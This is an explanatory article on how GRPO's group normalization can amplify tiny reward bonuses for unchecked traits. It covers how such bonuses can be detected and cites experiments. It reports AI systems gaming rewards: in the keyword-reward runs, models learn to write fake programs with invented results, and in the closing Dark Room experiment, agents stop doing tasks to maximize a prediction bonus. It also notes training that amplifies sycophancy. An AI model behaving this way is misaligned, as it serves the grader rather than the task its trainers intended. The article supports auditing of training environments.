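# How policy optimization amplifies small reward bonuses for unchecked behaviors

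## Reinforcement learning on graded tasks, and what the grader leaves open

Reinforcement learning trains a system by scoring its actions and making the higher-scoring ones more likely. A language model's actions are pieces of text, such as attempts at math or programming problems. A program grades each attempt, and an optimizer adjusts the model's parameters to make attempts like the successful ones more likely. Nobody has to write a correct solution for the model to copy. The trainer supplies tasks and the programs that grade them, which together make up an environment.

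Earlier work on language models mostly took the score from a second model that predicted what human raters would prefer. *Tulu 3* (2024), a published recipe for the later stages of training an open model, introduced the name "reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards" for a simpler arrangement. The second model is replaced by a verifier, the part of the environment that checks answers. A correct answer earns a fixed reward, and anything else earns nothing. The recipe used about 30,000 prompts, half of them mathematics problems and half instructions with constraints that a program can test. For a mathematics problem, the verifier extracts the final answer and compares it with a reference. For a programming task, it usually runs unit tests, which are short programs that call the submitted code and compare its output with the expected output. The reward for a correct answer is usually 1,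 though *Tulu 3* used 10.

The people who train a model often did not write the environments they train it on. Kolavi, Tunstall and colleagues (2026), in *The ultimate guide to RL environments*, count more than 4,000 community-built environments on one public hub and several thousand more on two others. Startups and older data vendors also sell environments, at typical prices of $200 to $2,000 per task, according to Barber and Denain, who interviewed 18 people in the trade for the research group Epoch AI. With so many environments, a trainer is unlikely to have read every grading program line by line.

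### From attempts to an update

Training repeats a loop in which the model first attempts the same task several times. Each complete attempt is a rollout, and the rollouts for one task form a group of size G. They differ because the model picks each token (a word or part of a word) at random, using probabilities it computes from the text so far. The verifier then gives each rollout a reward. The training program converts each reward into an advantage, a number that determines how strongly to raise or lower that rollout's probability, and the optimizer changes the parameters accordingly.

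Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, write the basic update, the policy gradient, in a form equivalent to this:

g = average over sampled tokens of [ A_t · ∇_θ log π_θ(a_t | s_t) ]

Here θ is the model's parameters, and π_θ(a_t | s_t) is the probability the model gives to token a_t after the text s_t. The gradient of the logarithm of this probability is the direction to move the parameters to raise it. The advantage A_t multiplies this gradient, so a positive advantage makes the token more likely in that context, a negative one makes it less likely, and an advantage of zero contributes nothing to the update.

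Methods differ chiefly in how they compute the advantage. Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO, which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced, compares each rollout with the others in its group:

A_i = (r_i − mean) / (standard deviation + ε)

The mean and standard deviation are taken over the group's G rewards. The tiny constant ε only prevents division by zero. *DeepSeekMath* omits it, while *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of verifier errors, includes it. Suppose that five of eight rollouts pass. The mean reward is 0.625 and the standard deviation is about 0.48, so each passing rollout gets an advantage of about +0.77 and each failing one about −1.29. If only one of the eight passes, its advantage is about +2.65, so the update reinforces a rare success much more strongly than a common one.

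GRPO is based on an older method, proximal policy optimization (PPO). PPO compares rewards with the predictions of a value model, a second network trained alongside the language model to predict the reward from a given point in the text. GRPO drops this network, which is typically about as large as the language model, and uses the group's average reward as the baseline.

The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains that GRPO often uses many more samples per prompt than PPO because a rollout's advantage depends entirely on how its reward compares with those of the other rollouts for the same prompt. *DeepSeekMath* used 64 samples per prompt, and the default in Hugging Face's implementation, *GRPO Trainer*, is 8.

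When the reward arrives at the end of an attempt, GRPO gives every token in the rollout the same advantage, regardless of which tokens earned the reward. If a program passes its tests, training raises the probability of the loop that solved the problem, but also of the variable names, blank lines and comments. Only averaging over many rollouts separates useful features from idle ones. Updates repeatedly raise the probability of a feature that correlates with higher reward, whereas they raise the probability of an unrelated feature on some rollouts and lower it on others.

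The other consequence is that a task contributes nothing to the update when every rollout in its group earns the same reward, because every reward then equals the mean and every advantage is zero. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (Bay and Yearick, 2026) estimates from the recorded solve rates of 215,608 mathematics problems that about 44% of groups of 8 would be unanimous, either all right or all wrong. An all-correct group teaches the model nothing as long as the reward is strictly pass or fail.

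GRPO can also penalize the model for drifting from a reference model, usually the model from before reinforcement learning began. The KL coefficient β sets the weight of this penalty. *DeepSeekMath* used a β of 0.04, but Hugging Face's software sets it to 0 by default, and its documentation describes leaving the penalty out as common practice. When β is 0, no term in the objective keeps the model's incidental habits near their starting point.

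### What a passing test leaves undecided

Suppose a task asks for a function that returns the largest number in a list. One solution goes through the list, keeping the largest value so far. Another sorts the list and takes the last element, and a third calls a built-in function. A solution may name its variable `m` or `current_maximum`, and may have a comment on every line or none. All of these programs pass the same tests and earn the same reward of 1, although a reviewer would prefer some to others. One researcher told Barber and Denain that in real coding environments, too, many solutions probably pass the unit tests, and some make better engineering trade-offs than others. This is a shortcoming for people who build graders, and it also means that a large part of what a model writes is not checked.

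A trait is a recognizable feature of the output, such as a phrase or a coding habit, that the verifier does not examine. The trait rate p is the share of the model's outputs that show it. If outputs with the trait pass exactly as often as outputs without it, a pass/fail verifier gives both kinds the same average advantage, so training does not systematically move p in either direction. p will still vary a little from update to update, because the few rollouts that show the trait may pass or fail by chance.

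The verifier may still affect a trait indirectly. A comment that outlines the plan before the code might help the model write code that works, in which case rewarding correct code would make such comments more common, even though no test checks them. There is some experimental support for this. Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, trained small models on arithmetic and tracked particular three-token sequences in their outputs. Rare sequences that tended to accompany correct answers became more frequent during training, while rare ones that tended to accompany wrong answers became rarer. The grader in those runs also rewarded the sequences directly, so the result does not isolate the indirect effect, but it does suggest that training can change a trait the verifier never checks.

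### A small bonus on top of a correct answer

Kolavi and colleagues observe that environment builders almost always end up with a mixed reward, which uses weights to combine programmatic tests for what a program can verify with a language model's judgments of the rest. Hugging Face's trainer accepts several reward functions and by default adds their outputs. A slight preference for an irrelevant feature can enter through any of these terms. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes an accidental case, in which a reward for a playful style turned out to favor metaphors with creatures in them.

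The scenario here is the simplest version of this. In some environments, a correct solution earns 1, plus a small bonus b if it shows the trait. An incorrect solution earns 0 either way. The remaining environments give plain pass/fail rewards, and nothing else in training rewards or punishes the trait. That last condition is an idealization, since a real run might include a style judge that marks the trait down or a length penalty that slightly reduces its reward. But it is plausible for a few words in a comment, which take up almost no space and break no test.

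Most research on faulty graders concerns a different fault, which is paying for wrong answers. In one set of experiments Egashira and colleagues had the verifier give full reward to any output containing a chosen keyword, whether or not the arithmetic was right. The two schemes differ in what they pay for each kind of output, here with a bonus of 0.02:

| Output | Plain pass/fail | Small bonus | Full reward for the keyword |
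|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, without the trait or keyword | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Correct, with it | 1 | 1.02 | 1 |
| Wrong, without it | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Wrong, with it | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Rewarding wrong answers damages the skill that training was meant to build. When the keyword was "Certainly", the models learned to open with that word and still reasoned mostly correctly, but their accuracy stopped improving too early. When it was "python", they learned to write something resembling a program, followed by an invented result. Gupta and Joshi report final accuracies of 85.6% with a clean verifier, 64.3% with "Certainly" and 0.6% with "python". A trainer who monitored accuracy would know that something had gone wrong.

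A bonus that only correct solutions can earn gives no such warning. Every correct output still gets a higher reward than every wrong one, so training still favors solving the task, and accuracy can rise as it would without the bonus. Standard measures of verifier quality also miss the bonus. Gupta and Joshi define a false positive as a reward for an incorrect response and a false negative as the rejection of a correct one. By those definitions, a grader that gives some correct programs 1.02 and the others 1 makes no errors. It also meets the standard that one of Barber and Denain's interviewees set for a sound environment, that "high reward must mean the task was actually solved."

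Some findings from the research on wrong answers also apply here. Egashira and colleagues distinguish random grading errors, which do not depend on what the model wrote, from systematic ones, which depend on some property of the output and which the model can therefore learn to trigger. The bonus is systematic in this sense. The "python" runs also show that rewarding a word may reinforce a whole manner of answering that comes with it, so a bonus for a harmless-looking trait may reinforce other traits too. However, the effect sizes do not apply here, because in those runs the keyword could turn a reward of 0 into a reward of 1, fifty times the difference that a bonus of 0.02 makes.

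### A comment phrase worth 0.02

Suppose the task is to write a short program. The reward is 1 if all the tests pass and 0 otherwise, and the group size is 8. The trait is a harmless phrase in a comment, such as "nice and tidy". Before training, the phrase appears in 1% of the model's outputs, so the initial trait rate p0 is 0.01. A correct program that contains the phrase earns a bonus b of 0.02, for a total reward of 1.02.

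The bonus is hard to see at first. The chance that a group of 8 rollouts contains the phrase at least once is 1 − 0.99^8, or about 7.7%, so the bonus has no effect in about twelve of every thirteen groups. A training step with 64 tasks and 8 rollouts per task yields 512 rollouts. About five of them will contain the phrase, and only those that pass their tests receive the bonus. Even if every program passed, the bonus would raise the average reward only from 1 to 1.0002. If the phrase spread to every output, the average would reach 1.02, a rise that one could easily mistake for ordinary progress.

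The bonus has an effect only if the model already produces the phrase occasionally, because this kind of training reinforces only what appears in rollouts.

Anyone deciding whether to admit such an environment to a training run has to answer six questions, in this order:

1. How much more reward does an output earn, on average, for showing the trait? This includes the bonus itself and any difference in how often outputs with the trait pass the tests.
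2. What does the algorithm make of that difference when it computes advantages, given that division by the group's standard deviation can cancel the size of the bonus?
3. Starting from p0, how many training steps does the trait need to become common?
4. How large must b be to have this effect against the noise of sampling and whatever penalty β imposes?
5. What share f of the training environments must pay the bonus?
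6. Does the trait, once learned, stay within the kind of task that paid for it, or does it also appear elsewhere?

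## Measuring how much reward a trait earns

A trait's advantage in reward combines the bonus b with any difference in pass rates. Let q1 be the pass rate of outputs with the trait and q0 the pass rate of outputs without it. The gap in average reward is then

gap = q1 · (1 + b) − q0 = (q1 − q0) + b · q1

Suppose half of all programs pass, with or without the phrase "nice and tidy". A bonus of 0.02 then creates a gap of 0.01. A pass rate one percentage point higher would create the same gap with no bonus.

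To isolate the bonus, a trainer should compare only correct outputs. These all earn the same reward of 1 for passing, so any difference in their total reward must come from another component.

The comparison should also stay within a single task. Suppose half the tasks in a suite are easy, with a pass rate of 90%, and half are hard, with a pass rate of 30%. Suppose also that the model writes the phrase in 2% of its easy programs and 0.5% of its hard ones. Across the suite, programs with the phrase pass 78% of the time and the others about 60%, even though the phrase doesn't change the pass rate on any task. This spurious gap of 0.18 is nine times the bonus. GRPO compares rollouts only with others for the same task, so the gap would not affect it, and an audit should exclude it too. OpenAI also compared outputs for the same task when it traced its models' creature metaphors.

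### Why consistency matters more than size

A reward of 0.02 for a trait can matter even when graders make much larger errors, because most of those errors do not depend on the trait. Gupta and Joshi show how much random error training can tolerate. If a grader accepts a share a of wrong answers and rejects a share c of right ones, regardless of what else is in them, a right answer still earns 1 − a − c more than a wrong one on average. As long as this difference is positive, learning slows down but keeps its direction. In one run they report, flipping the rewards on 40% of the questions reduced the difference to 0.2. The model still improved from 4.8% to 72.0% on a mathematics benchmark, compared with 75.9% when trained on clean rewards. At 50% the difference is zero, and the model learned nothing. Tolerance varies between models, and a different one collapsed when 30% of the rewards were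 flipped.

Random errors affect outputs with and without the phrase equally, so on average they add nothing to the gap. Their total also grows more slowly than the bonus. Over n outputs with the phrase, a bonus of b per output adds up to n · b, while random errors with a standard deviation of σ add up to roughly σ · √n, in either direction. With b = 0.02 and σ = 0.1, the two are equal after 25 outputs. After 2,000 outputs, the bonus totals 40 units of reward and the errors about 4.5.

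A systematic error such as the bonus does not cancel in this way if it has the same sign across tasks. It would roughly cancel if half the environments added 0.02 for the phrase, the other half subtracted 0.02, and the phrase were equally common in both.

### From a reward gap to a change in behavior

A result about covariance links the gap to what training does to the trait. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) derived it in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* to explain why chatbots often agree more with users' mistaken beliefs after training on human preferences. The result holds for any behavior and any fixed reward, so it also applies to a phrase in a comment.

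They consider an idealized training process that finds the best trade-off between earning reward and staying close to the starting model. The solution multiplies the starting probability of each output by e^(r/β), where r is its reward, and then rescales so that the probabilities add up to 1. (Here β is the KL coefficient. Shapira and colleagues use the letter for its inverse, the strength of optimization.) Let T be 1 for an output with the trait and 0 for one without. On any given task, the trait rate then changes by exactly

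change in p = Cov(T, e^(r/β)) / Z

where Z is the average of e^(r/β), and the starting model supplies the outputs for both the covariance and the average. Under light optimization, meaning that β is large compared with the differences in reward, this simplifies to

change in p ≈ Cov(T, r) / β

The covariance of two quantities is the average of their product minus the product of their averages. For a yes/no trait it takes two lines to work out. Write m1 for the average reward with the trait and m0 for the average without it:

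Cov(T, r) = p · m1 − p · [p · m1 + (1 − p) · m0]

= p(1 − p) · (m1 − m0)

The second factor is the gap in average reward between outputs that show the trait and outputs that don't. Since p(1 − p) is never negative, the sign of this gap determines whether the trait becomes more or less common under light optimization. The requirement that the gap be positive for the trait to become more common is called the mean-gap condition. Over many tasks, the average of the covariances has to be positive instead.

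The size of the change depends on the factor p(1 − p), which is 0.0099 when the trait rate is 1% and 0.25 when it is 50%. The same gap therefore changes the rate about 25 times as much at 50% as at 1%. Shapira and colleagues conclude that optimization will barely amplify sycophancy in a model that almost never endorses a false belief. This holds for a single round of light optimization. In a long run, the factor grows as p rises from a low value, so a low starting rate delays the spread of a trait but doesn't rule it out.

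Under strong optimization, the mean gap can have the wrong sign, because e^(r/β) gives most of the weight to the highest rewards. Suppose that programs with the phrase pass 48% of the time, while other programs pass 50% of the time. With a bonus of 0.02 for each passing program that has the phrase, programs with the phrase earn 0.4896 on average and the others earn 0.5, so light optimization makes the phrase rarer. But the model gets better at the tasks as training continues. Once nearly all programs pass, with or without the phrase, the gap is close to +0.02 and the phrase begins to spread. Comparing rewards among correct outputs would reveal the bonus even at the start of training, when comparing average rewards would miss it.

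Shapira and colleagues tested the mean-gap condition on factual questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer or challenges a right one. For each prompt, they generated 64 responses with instructions to agree with the user and 64 with instructions to be accurate, then scored them with public reward models, which predict human preferences. On roughly 30 to 40% of prompts, the agreeing responses scored higher on average. They then sampled several answers from a separate model and kept the one with the highest score. Choosing from more samples increased agreement on prompts where the agreeing responses had scored higher on average, and reduced it where the accurate responses had.

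This supports the prediction about direction, but the main test selected among finished outputs and did not train a model. The only trained model in the comparison agreed with users more often than the model it started from, but the researchers did not break that result down by whether the gap was positive or negative. The different instructions may have changed the tone of the responses as well as their content, so some of the measured gap may be a reward for style.

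### Forecasts fixed before training

Wang, Zhang and colleagues reported a more direct test in *Forecasting How RLHF Responds to Reward-Model Edits Before Training* (November 2026). They changed a reward partway through training and used the covariance to predict how the model would respond. They fixed their forecasts before the runs began.

The experiment used six copies of a language model with 1.7 billion parameters, each already trained for 600 steps against a reward model. The researchers retrained the reward model to score certain features higher or lower: headers and bold type, list markers, closing summaries and lists of external resources. They made eight edited versions that combined these changes in a balanced pattern, and a ninth, the placebo, that was retrained in the same way but with no intended change. They then trained each of the six copies against each of the nine reward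 models for 200 steps, for a total of 54 runs. For each forecast, they sampled 16 responses to each of 200 prompts and scored them with the edited model and the placebo. They then computed, within each prompt, the covariance between each feature and the difference in score.

A rule set in advance excluded two of the eight edits because they made responses grow until many hit the length limit. The other six edits and four features gave 24 changes to predict. For 20 of these, the forecast had the same sign for all six copies, and it predicted the direction correctly for all 20. After the researchers fitted one scaling number per feature, the forecast also accounted for 82% of the size of the changes in headers, list markers and length.

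They compared this with a method many auditors would try first, which is to delete a feature from a finished response and measure how far the score falls. Forecasts from these deletions explained only 50% of the change. Nearly all of the shortfall was in length, where the deletions explained 7% of the change and the covariance explained 84%. Under a reward model that scored headers higher, the longer responses in which headers tended to appear also earned more. Deleting only the headers could not show this. The deletion test measures only the reward for the feature itself, but training also reinforces whatever tends to appear with it, which the covariance includes.

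The result also held under GRPO once the researchers divided each score by the standard deviation of the scores for its prompt. In that batch, which used three of the copies, all 22 forecasts with a stable sign were right, and the covariance explained 75% of the size. When the researchers replaced the reward model instead of editing it, they reused the scaling numbers from the earlier runs. All seven forecasts with a stable sign were right, and they explained 66% of the size.

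The same method works for a graded environment if the trainer takes the total reward minus the pass/fail result as the "change in reward". The forecast of direction should carry over better than the forecast of size, because size depends on a scaling number that has to come from an earlier run of the same training setup. Most of the features in this experiment were also common to begin with. The rarest, the list of resources, appeared in 3% of responses, and its scaling number was about a tenth as large as the others. A trait that starts at 1% might therefore move much less than forecast if the scaling number was fitted to common traits.

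A forecast also goes out of date, because the covariance describes the model that produced the samples. Shapira and colleagues prove that, as optimization gets stronger, the trait rate at each point changes at a rate equal to the covariance under the model at that point. In a further experiment, Wang and colleagues raised or lowered the score for formatting, trained for 400 steps and recomputed the covariance on the resulting models. With a KL coefficient of 0.02, the incentive to add formatting had fallen to 0.68 of its original value after the increase, about the same as in the placebo runs. After the decrease, the incentive to remove formatting had doubled with that coefficient, but with a coefficient of 0.005 it had reversed, so the reward model meant to discourage formatting now favored it relative to the placebo. The researchers do not know why.

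The covariance stopped predicting overall quality sooner. Its ranking of the six edits by how much they would widen the gap between the training reward and stronger judges' verdicts had a rank correlation of 0.94 with the observed ranking over steps 20 to 30, but −0.77 by steps 160 to 200. Wang and colleagues recommend repeating the measurement at a checkpoint. For example, the covariance for a bonus on a rare trait contains the factor p(1 − p), so it grows as the trait spreads.

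### How many outputs the comparison needs

The number of outputs needed to detect a bonus depends on how much the reward varies for other reasons. A common standard is a test at the 5% level with 80% power, which gives a false alarm in 5% of cases where there is no bonus and finds a real one in 80% of cases where there is. With equal numbers of outputs on each side, the usual formula is

n per side = 2 · (1.96 + 0.84)² · (σ/b)² ≈ 15.7 · (σ/b)²

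where σ is the standard deviation of the reward within each side. Suppose that the reward for correct programs includes a language model's judgment, which adds noise with a standard deviation of 0.1. Finding a bonus of 0.02 then takes 15.7 · 25, or about 390 outputs per side.

If the trainer leaves the failed programs in and the pass rate is 50%, pass/fail variation alone has a standard deviation of 0.5, and the formula gives about 9,800 per side. That figure is too low because only correct programs can earn the bonus, which shrinks the average gap to 0.01 and raises the requirement to about 39,000. Restricting the comparison to correct outputs reduces the required sample size by a factor of 100.

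A rare trait makes the two sides very unequal. If the phrase appears in 1% of outputs, collecting 390 examples would take 39,000 correct programs. The trainer can manage with fewer, because the other side is now so large that its average is almost free of noise. For N outputs in total,

N = (1.96 + 0.84)² · (σ/b)² / [p(1 − p)]

The factor p(1 − p) appears again, this time in the denominator. A low trait rate slows the trait's spread and also makes the bonus harder to detect.

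| Noise in the reward (σ) | Outputs per side if half show the trait | Total outputs if 1% show it | Of these, with the trait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | about 390 | about 19,800 | about 200 |
| 0.5 | about 9,800 | about 495,000 | about 5,000 |

Only correct outputs count toward the 19,800, so if half of all attempts pass, the trainer needs about 39,600 rollouts, about as many as 77 training steps produce at 512 rollouts each. Wang and colleagues based each forecast on 3,200 responses, which would contain the phrase about 32 times. Even if all 3,200 were correct, a sample of that size could reliably detect only a bonus of about 0.05 or more.

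Two other methods need fewer programs. The trainer can instruct the model to use the phrase in half of its programs, much as Shapira and colleagues instructed theirs to agree. About 780 correct programs are then enough at the lower noise level, though the instruction may change other things about the programs. The trainer can also insert the phrase into finished programs and grade each one with and without it, so that the two versions differ only in the phrase. If the grader is deterministic, one pair is enough to reveal a bonus on that task. But like Wang and colleagues' deletions, this method measures only the reward the grader gives for the phrase itself.

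All of these tests require the trainer to suspect a particular trait. Testing 1,000 candidate phrases at the 5% level would produce about 50 false alarms. A stricter threshold for each phrase can keep the chance of any false alarm at 5%. This takes only about three times as many outputs, and the same outputs can be used to test every phrase. A harder problem is that the list may not include the trait that is earning reward.

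### Suites in which only some tasks pay

The calculation so far assumes that the bonus applies to every task. If it applies to only one in a hundred, the average bonus over the suite is 0.0002, and the number of outputs needed to detect it rises by a factor of 10,000, so averaging over the suite will not reveal it.

Real graders do have faults this uneven. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (Zhang, 2026) studied a public set of short programming tasks whose tests accept some wrong programs. Before training, Zhang sampled 16 programs per task from the model and ran them against both the original tests, about three per task, and a larger set of about a hundred. Zhang flagged the 77 of 250 training tasks where at least one program passed the original tests but failed the larger set. Zhang then ran GRPO five times with the original tests as the reward, having preregistered the main comparisons.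 On the flagged tasks, 45.9% of the rewarded rollouts were false positives, against 2.1% on the other tasks. Repairing the tests of just 18 tasks would have removed about half of the rewarded false positives.

Wrong programs that passed the tests earned exactly as much as right ones in the same group, so nothing in the comparison favored them over the right ones. The share of false positives did not grow over 400 steps, and Zhang found no growth in 800-step runs on two other models, although for one of them the test could have missed a moderate rise. A bonus does create a difference between passing programs, so these results don't show whether a trait that earns a bonus would become more common. The unevenness carries over to bonuses, as does the finding that a quick check of each task before training predicted fairly well where the false positives would appear (a rank correlation of 0.80).

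The check also missed 74 tasks that turned out during training to accept wrong programs, and Zhang attributes the misses to undersampling. On one of these tasks, only four of the 16 sampled programs had passed the original tests, and finding no false positives among four is compatible with a true rate as high as 60%. The problem is much worse for a rare trait. If the phrase appears in 1% of correct outputs and the check samples 16 correct outputs per task, the phrase would be absent from the samples on 85% of tasks, so the check would provide no information about those tasks. It takes about 300 correct outputs to have a 95% chance of seeing the phrase even once.

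Testing each task separately also produces more false alarms. To keep the chance of any false alarm across 250 tasks at 5%, each task would need about 1,040 outputs per side at the lower noise level, up from 390. Pooling tasks that share a grading program or a supplier would usually be better, since a bonus in shared code would affect all of them.

### Traits that accompany quality

A trait can also earn reward when the grader gives nothing for it. In an extreme case from *Alignment Tampering*, Hahm, Hadfield-Menell and Lee (2026) trained a model to respond to prompts containing "can you" with either a good answer that mentioned "AI" or a poor answer that did not. They then used ordinary methods to train the model toward preferred answers, with a language model ranking the answers for helpfulness and harmlessness. When two answers had similar content, this judge usually preferred the one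 without "AI", but the share of answers containing the word still rose from about 19% to nearly 100%.

Part of the explanation is that the reward model learned from those rankings to favor the word itself, but this preference was not necessary. Hahm and colleagues also used four outside reward models, all of which scored answers without the word higher when the content was otherwise similar. Choosing the highest-scoring of several answers still made "AI" more common, because the answers that contained it were better.

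The effect depended on how much better the answers with the word were. When they were only slightly better, choosing the best of 16 raised the word's rate from 11.0% to 33.2%, but the rate did not rise when quality was equal. This agrees with the mean-gap condition, which does not depend on why the reward is higher. The researchers deliberately created the link between the word and quality, and leave open whether such links arise in ordinary training.

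If inserting the phrase into a finished program raises its reward, the grader is rewarding the phrase itself, and the trainer can correct the grader to remove the bonus. If outputs with the phrase earn more but inserting it does not change the reward, the phrase accompanies something else that the grader rewards, and correcting the grader will not stop the phrase from spreading.

Under a pass/fail verifier, this usually takes the form of a difference in pass rates, the q1 − q0 in the formula for the gap. Comparing correct outputs cannot reveal the difference, and measuring it directly requires many outputs. At a pass rate of about 50%, detecting a difference of one percentage point takes about 39,000 outputs with the trait and 39,000 without it. If only 1% of outputs show the trait, it takes about two million in total. Few trainers would sample that many before a run, so they are likely to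 discover such an advantage only after the trait has begun to spread.

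## What group-relative normalization does to a small bonus

Rewards affect the model only through the advantages. Because GRPO divides by the group's standard deviation, the weight of a bonus depends on how much rewards vary across the group's rollouts. A bonus of 0.02 is a minor adjustment when some rollouts solve the problem and others fail, but when all of them solve it or all fail, the bonus can count as much as solving the problem does on other tasks.

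### When some rollouts fail

Take a group of eight programs. Four fail, three pass without the phrase "nice and tidy", and one passes with it. The rewards are 0 four times, 1 three times and 1.02 once, which gives a mean of 0.5025 and a standard deviation of about 0.5025 as well. The advantages are then

failed: (0 − 0.5025) / 0.5025 = −1.00

correct, without the phrase: (1 − 0.5025) / 0.5025 = +0.99

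correct, with the phrase: (1.02 − 0.5025) / 0.5025 = +1.03

With no bonus, all four correct programs would have an advantage of +1.00. With the bonus, the advantage of the program with the phrase is 0.04 higher than that of the other correct ones. This gap equals b divided by the standard deviation, which comes almost entirely from the difference between passing and failing, so halving b halves the gap. In a group of eight with at least one pass and one failure, the standard deviation is between about 0.33 and 0.5, so a bonus of 0.02 produces a gap of 0.04 to 0.06. The gap between a correct and a failed program is about 2 in this example, so the bonus is roughly as small relative to the pass-fail difference as it was before normalization.

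### When every rollout passes

Now suppose that all eight programs pass and one of them contains the phrase. The rewards are 1 seven times and 1.02 once, and the mean is 1.0025. The program with the phrase is 0.0175 above the mean and each of the others is 0.0025 below it. The standard deviation is only 0.0066, because no failures contribute to it. Dividing gives

with the phrase: 0.0175 / 0.0066 = +2.65

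without the phrase: −0.0025 / 0.0066 = −0.38

A bonus of 0.002 would make all three quantities ten times smaller and leave the advantages unchanged. In general, if m of the G correct rollouts show the trait,

A(with the trait) = b · (1 − m/G) / [b · √(m(G − m)) / G] = √((G − m) / m)

A(without it) = −√(m / (G − m))

The bonus b appears in both the numerator and the denominator and cancels. The gap in this example is 3.02, about 76 times the gap in the mixed group. (Some implementations compute the standard deviation with G − 1 in place of G, which changes the two advantages to +2.47 and −0.35.)

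These are the same advantages that GRPO assigns when one program out of eight passes and seven fail. Bay and Yearick prove that for 0/1 rewards the update from one group, leaving aside clipping and the KL penalty, is exactly

g = [√(k(G − k)) / G] · (s_right − s_wrong)

where k is the number of correct rollouts, and s_right and s_wrong are the average gradients of log-probability for the right and wrong ones. GRPO's advantages do not change if one adds a constant to every reward or multiplies them all by a positive number, so rewards of 1 and 1.02 lead to the same update as rewards of 0 and 1. In an all-correct group the formula therefore holds with m in place of k, and with "has the phrase" and "lacks the phrase" in place of "right" and "wrong". Under a plain pass/fail reward, this group would have contributed nothing. With the bonus, it contributes an update toward the phrase as large as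 the update that a lone correct answer produces toward correctness.

Several research groups came across this cancellation while working on other problems. Gwak and Ritter (2026), in *Self-Improvement with Auxiliary Rewards*, trained small models to agree with the majority answer in each group, and added up to 0.05 to the reward for certain patterns in the model's token-by-token uncertainty. They derive the cancellation for unanimous groups and show that it fails in mixed ones. Chang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *APR*, penalized correct answers for the tokens a model uses to recheck a result it already has, and found that the size of the penalty cancels out when every answer in the group is correct. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *EFRame*, warn that extra rewards for things like length and format dominate the advantages when every rollout in a group has the same accuracy, so they use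 0/1 rewards wherever they can.

### When the cancellation holds

The bonus must be large compared with ε, the constant that GRPO adds to the standard deviation. Gwak and Ritter use an ε of 0.000001. Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Many Right Answers, One Training Example*, who train models to recommend films, books and music, use 0.0001. The advantage of a single program with the phrase in an all-correct group of eight is then:

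| Bonus b | ε = 0.000001 | ε = 0.0001 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 2.65 | 2.61 |
| 0.001 | 2.64 | 2.03 |
| 0.0001 | 2.57 | 0.66 |

The advantage falls to half its full value when b is about three times ε. A trainer could set ε much higher to suppress small bonuses, but at these settings ε does not suppress a bonus of 0.02.

The bonus must also be the main source of spread among the correct rollouts. If the reward includes a language model's score with a standard deviation of 0.1, that variation sets the divisor, and the gap is about 0.02 / 0.1 = 0.2. The gap then depends on the size of b again, although it is still five times as large as in the mixed group. If the score's standard deviation were only 0.001, the bonus would still dominate the spread whenever the phrase appeared, so the score would offer almost no protection.

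Li and colleagues prove a general version of this for fractional rewards. They train on online requests that several people have answered, and one reward they tried gives each title the share of those people who named it. If 40 people replied, a title that one of them named earns 0.025. If that is the only hit in its group, the title gets the same advantage as one that all 40 named, so the division amplifies a single vote 40-fold. They describe this as a worst case. With 0/1 rewards and groups of eight, the divisor varies by at most a factor of 1.51. One of their models diverged when trained on the fractional reward, but another trained normally with the same reward after they added controls on list length.

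The size of a coefficient can still matter over a whole run, because most runs contain mixed groups. Chang and colleagues trained a model under GRPO with penalties of 0.0002 and 0.0005 per redundant token. With the smaller penalty, accuracy improved 4.0% more and length fell 4.4% less. Before training, answers averaged about 1,400 redundant tokens, so the two penalties initially came to about 0.28 and 0.70 per answer, large even compared with the reward for a correct answer. A bonus of 0.02 has little effect in mixed groups, so much more of its influence comes from groups where every answer is correct.

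### Why easy tasks give the bonus more weight

The chance of an all-correct group rises steeply with the pass rate. The table covers the case where a correct program is the only one in its group of eight to contain the phrase. It shows the chance that the other seven all pass and, for a bonus of 0.02, the average gap between that program's advantage and those of the other correct programs.

| Pass rate | Chance that the other seven pass | Average gap under GRPO | Average gap without the division |
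|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.8% | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| 70% | 8.2% | 0.29 | 0.02 |
| 90% | 47.8% | 1.48 | 0.02 |
| 99% | 93.2% | 2.82 | 0.02 |

Even at a pass rate of 50%, the rare all-correct groups account for about a third of the average gap. At 90% they account for nearly all of it, and the size of the bonus has little effect. Reducing b from 0.02 to 0.002 at that pass rate lowers the average gap only from 1.48 to 1.45.

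Training raises the pass rate, so a bonus that has little effect on a new task has more influence as the model gets better at the task. Under GRPO, a small bonus has the most influence per rollout in environments that the model already solves almost every time, though these may look harmless because the model has little left to learn from them.

Larger groups are less often unanimous. At a pass rate of 90%, every program is correct in only about 0.1% of groups of 64, compared with 43% of groups of 8. At 99%, however, every program is correct in about half of the groups of 64, and if only one program in such a group has the phrase, it gets an advantage of 7.9.

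### The Dark Room experiments

*The Dark Room in the Reward Channel* (Wang, 2026) provides the most direct experimental evidence that the division causes this amplification. The title refers to an old puzzle: if agents act to minimize surprise, as some theories hold, why don't they stay in a dark room, where nothing unexpected happens?

Wang trained language models with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters as agents in ALFWorld, a text-based simulation of household tasks. An agent had up to 50 steps per attempt and earned a reward of 10 for completing the task and 0 for failing. At each step it also predicted simple features of what it would observe next, such as its location, and a program checked the prediction. The auxiliary reward was 0.1 times the change in prediction score since the previous step. Over a whole attempt, these rewards add up to at most 0.1 in either direction, a hundredth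 of the reward for success.

The models nevertheless learned to predict perfectly and almost stopped completing tasks. The 4-billion-parameter model's success rate averaged 1.0% over the last six checks, compared with 49.5% for the same training without the auxiliary reward. The same thing happened at all three model sizes. A collapsed agent visited 1.25 locations per attempt, compared with 4.6 for a healthy one, and repeated its previous action 93% of the time. It also made fewer invalid moves than the healthy agent, so it scored better on that measure.

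The cause was groups in which every attempt failed. All attempts in such a group had the same task reward, so subtracting the mean removed it. This left mostly small differences in prediction reward, which the division enlarged to advantages of 5 to 9 in either direction. Updates from these groups favored predictable behavior, which reduced successes and so produced more groups in which every attempt failed. In the runs where Wang logged it, the share of all-fail groups rose to 100%.

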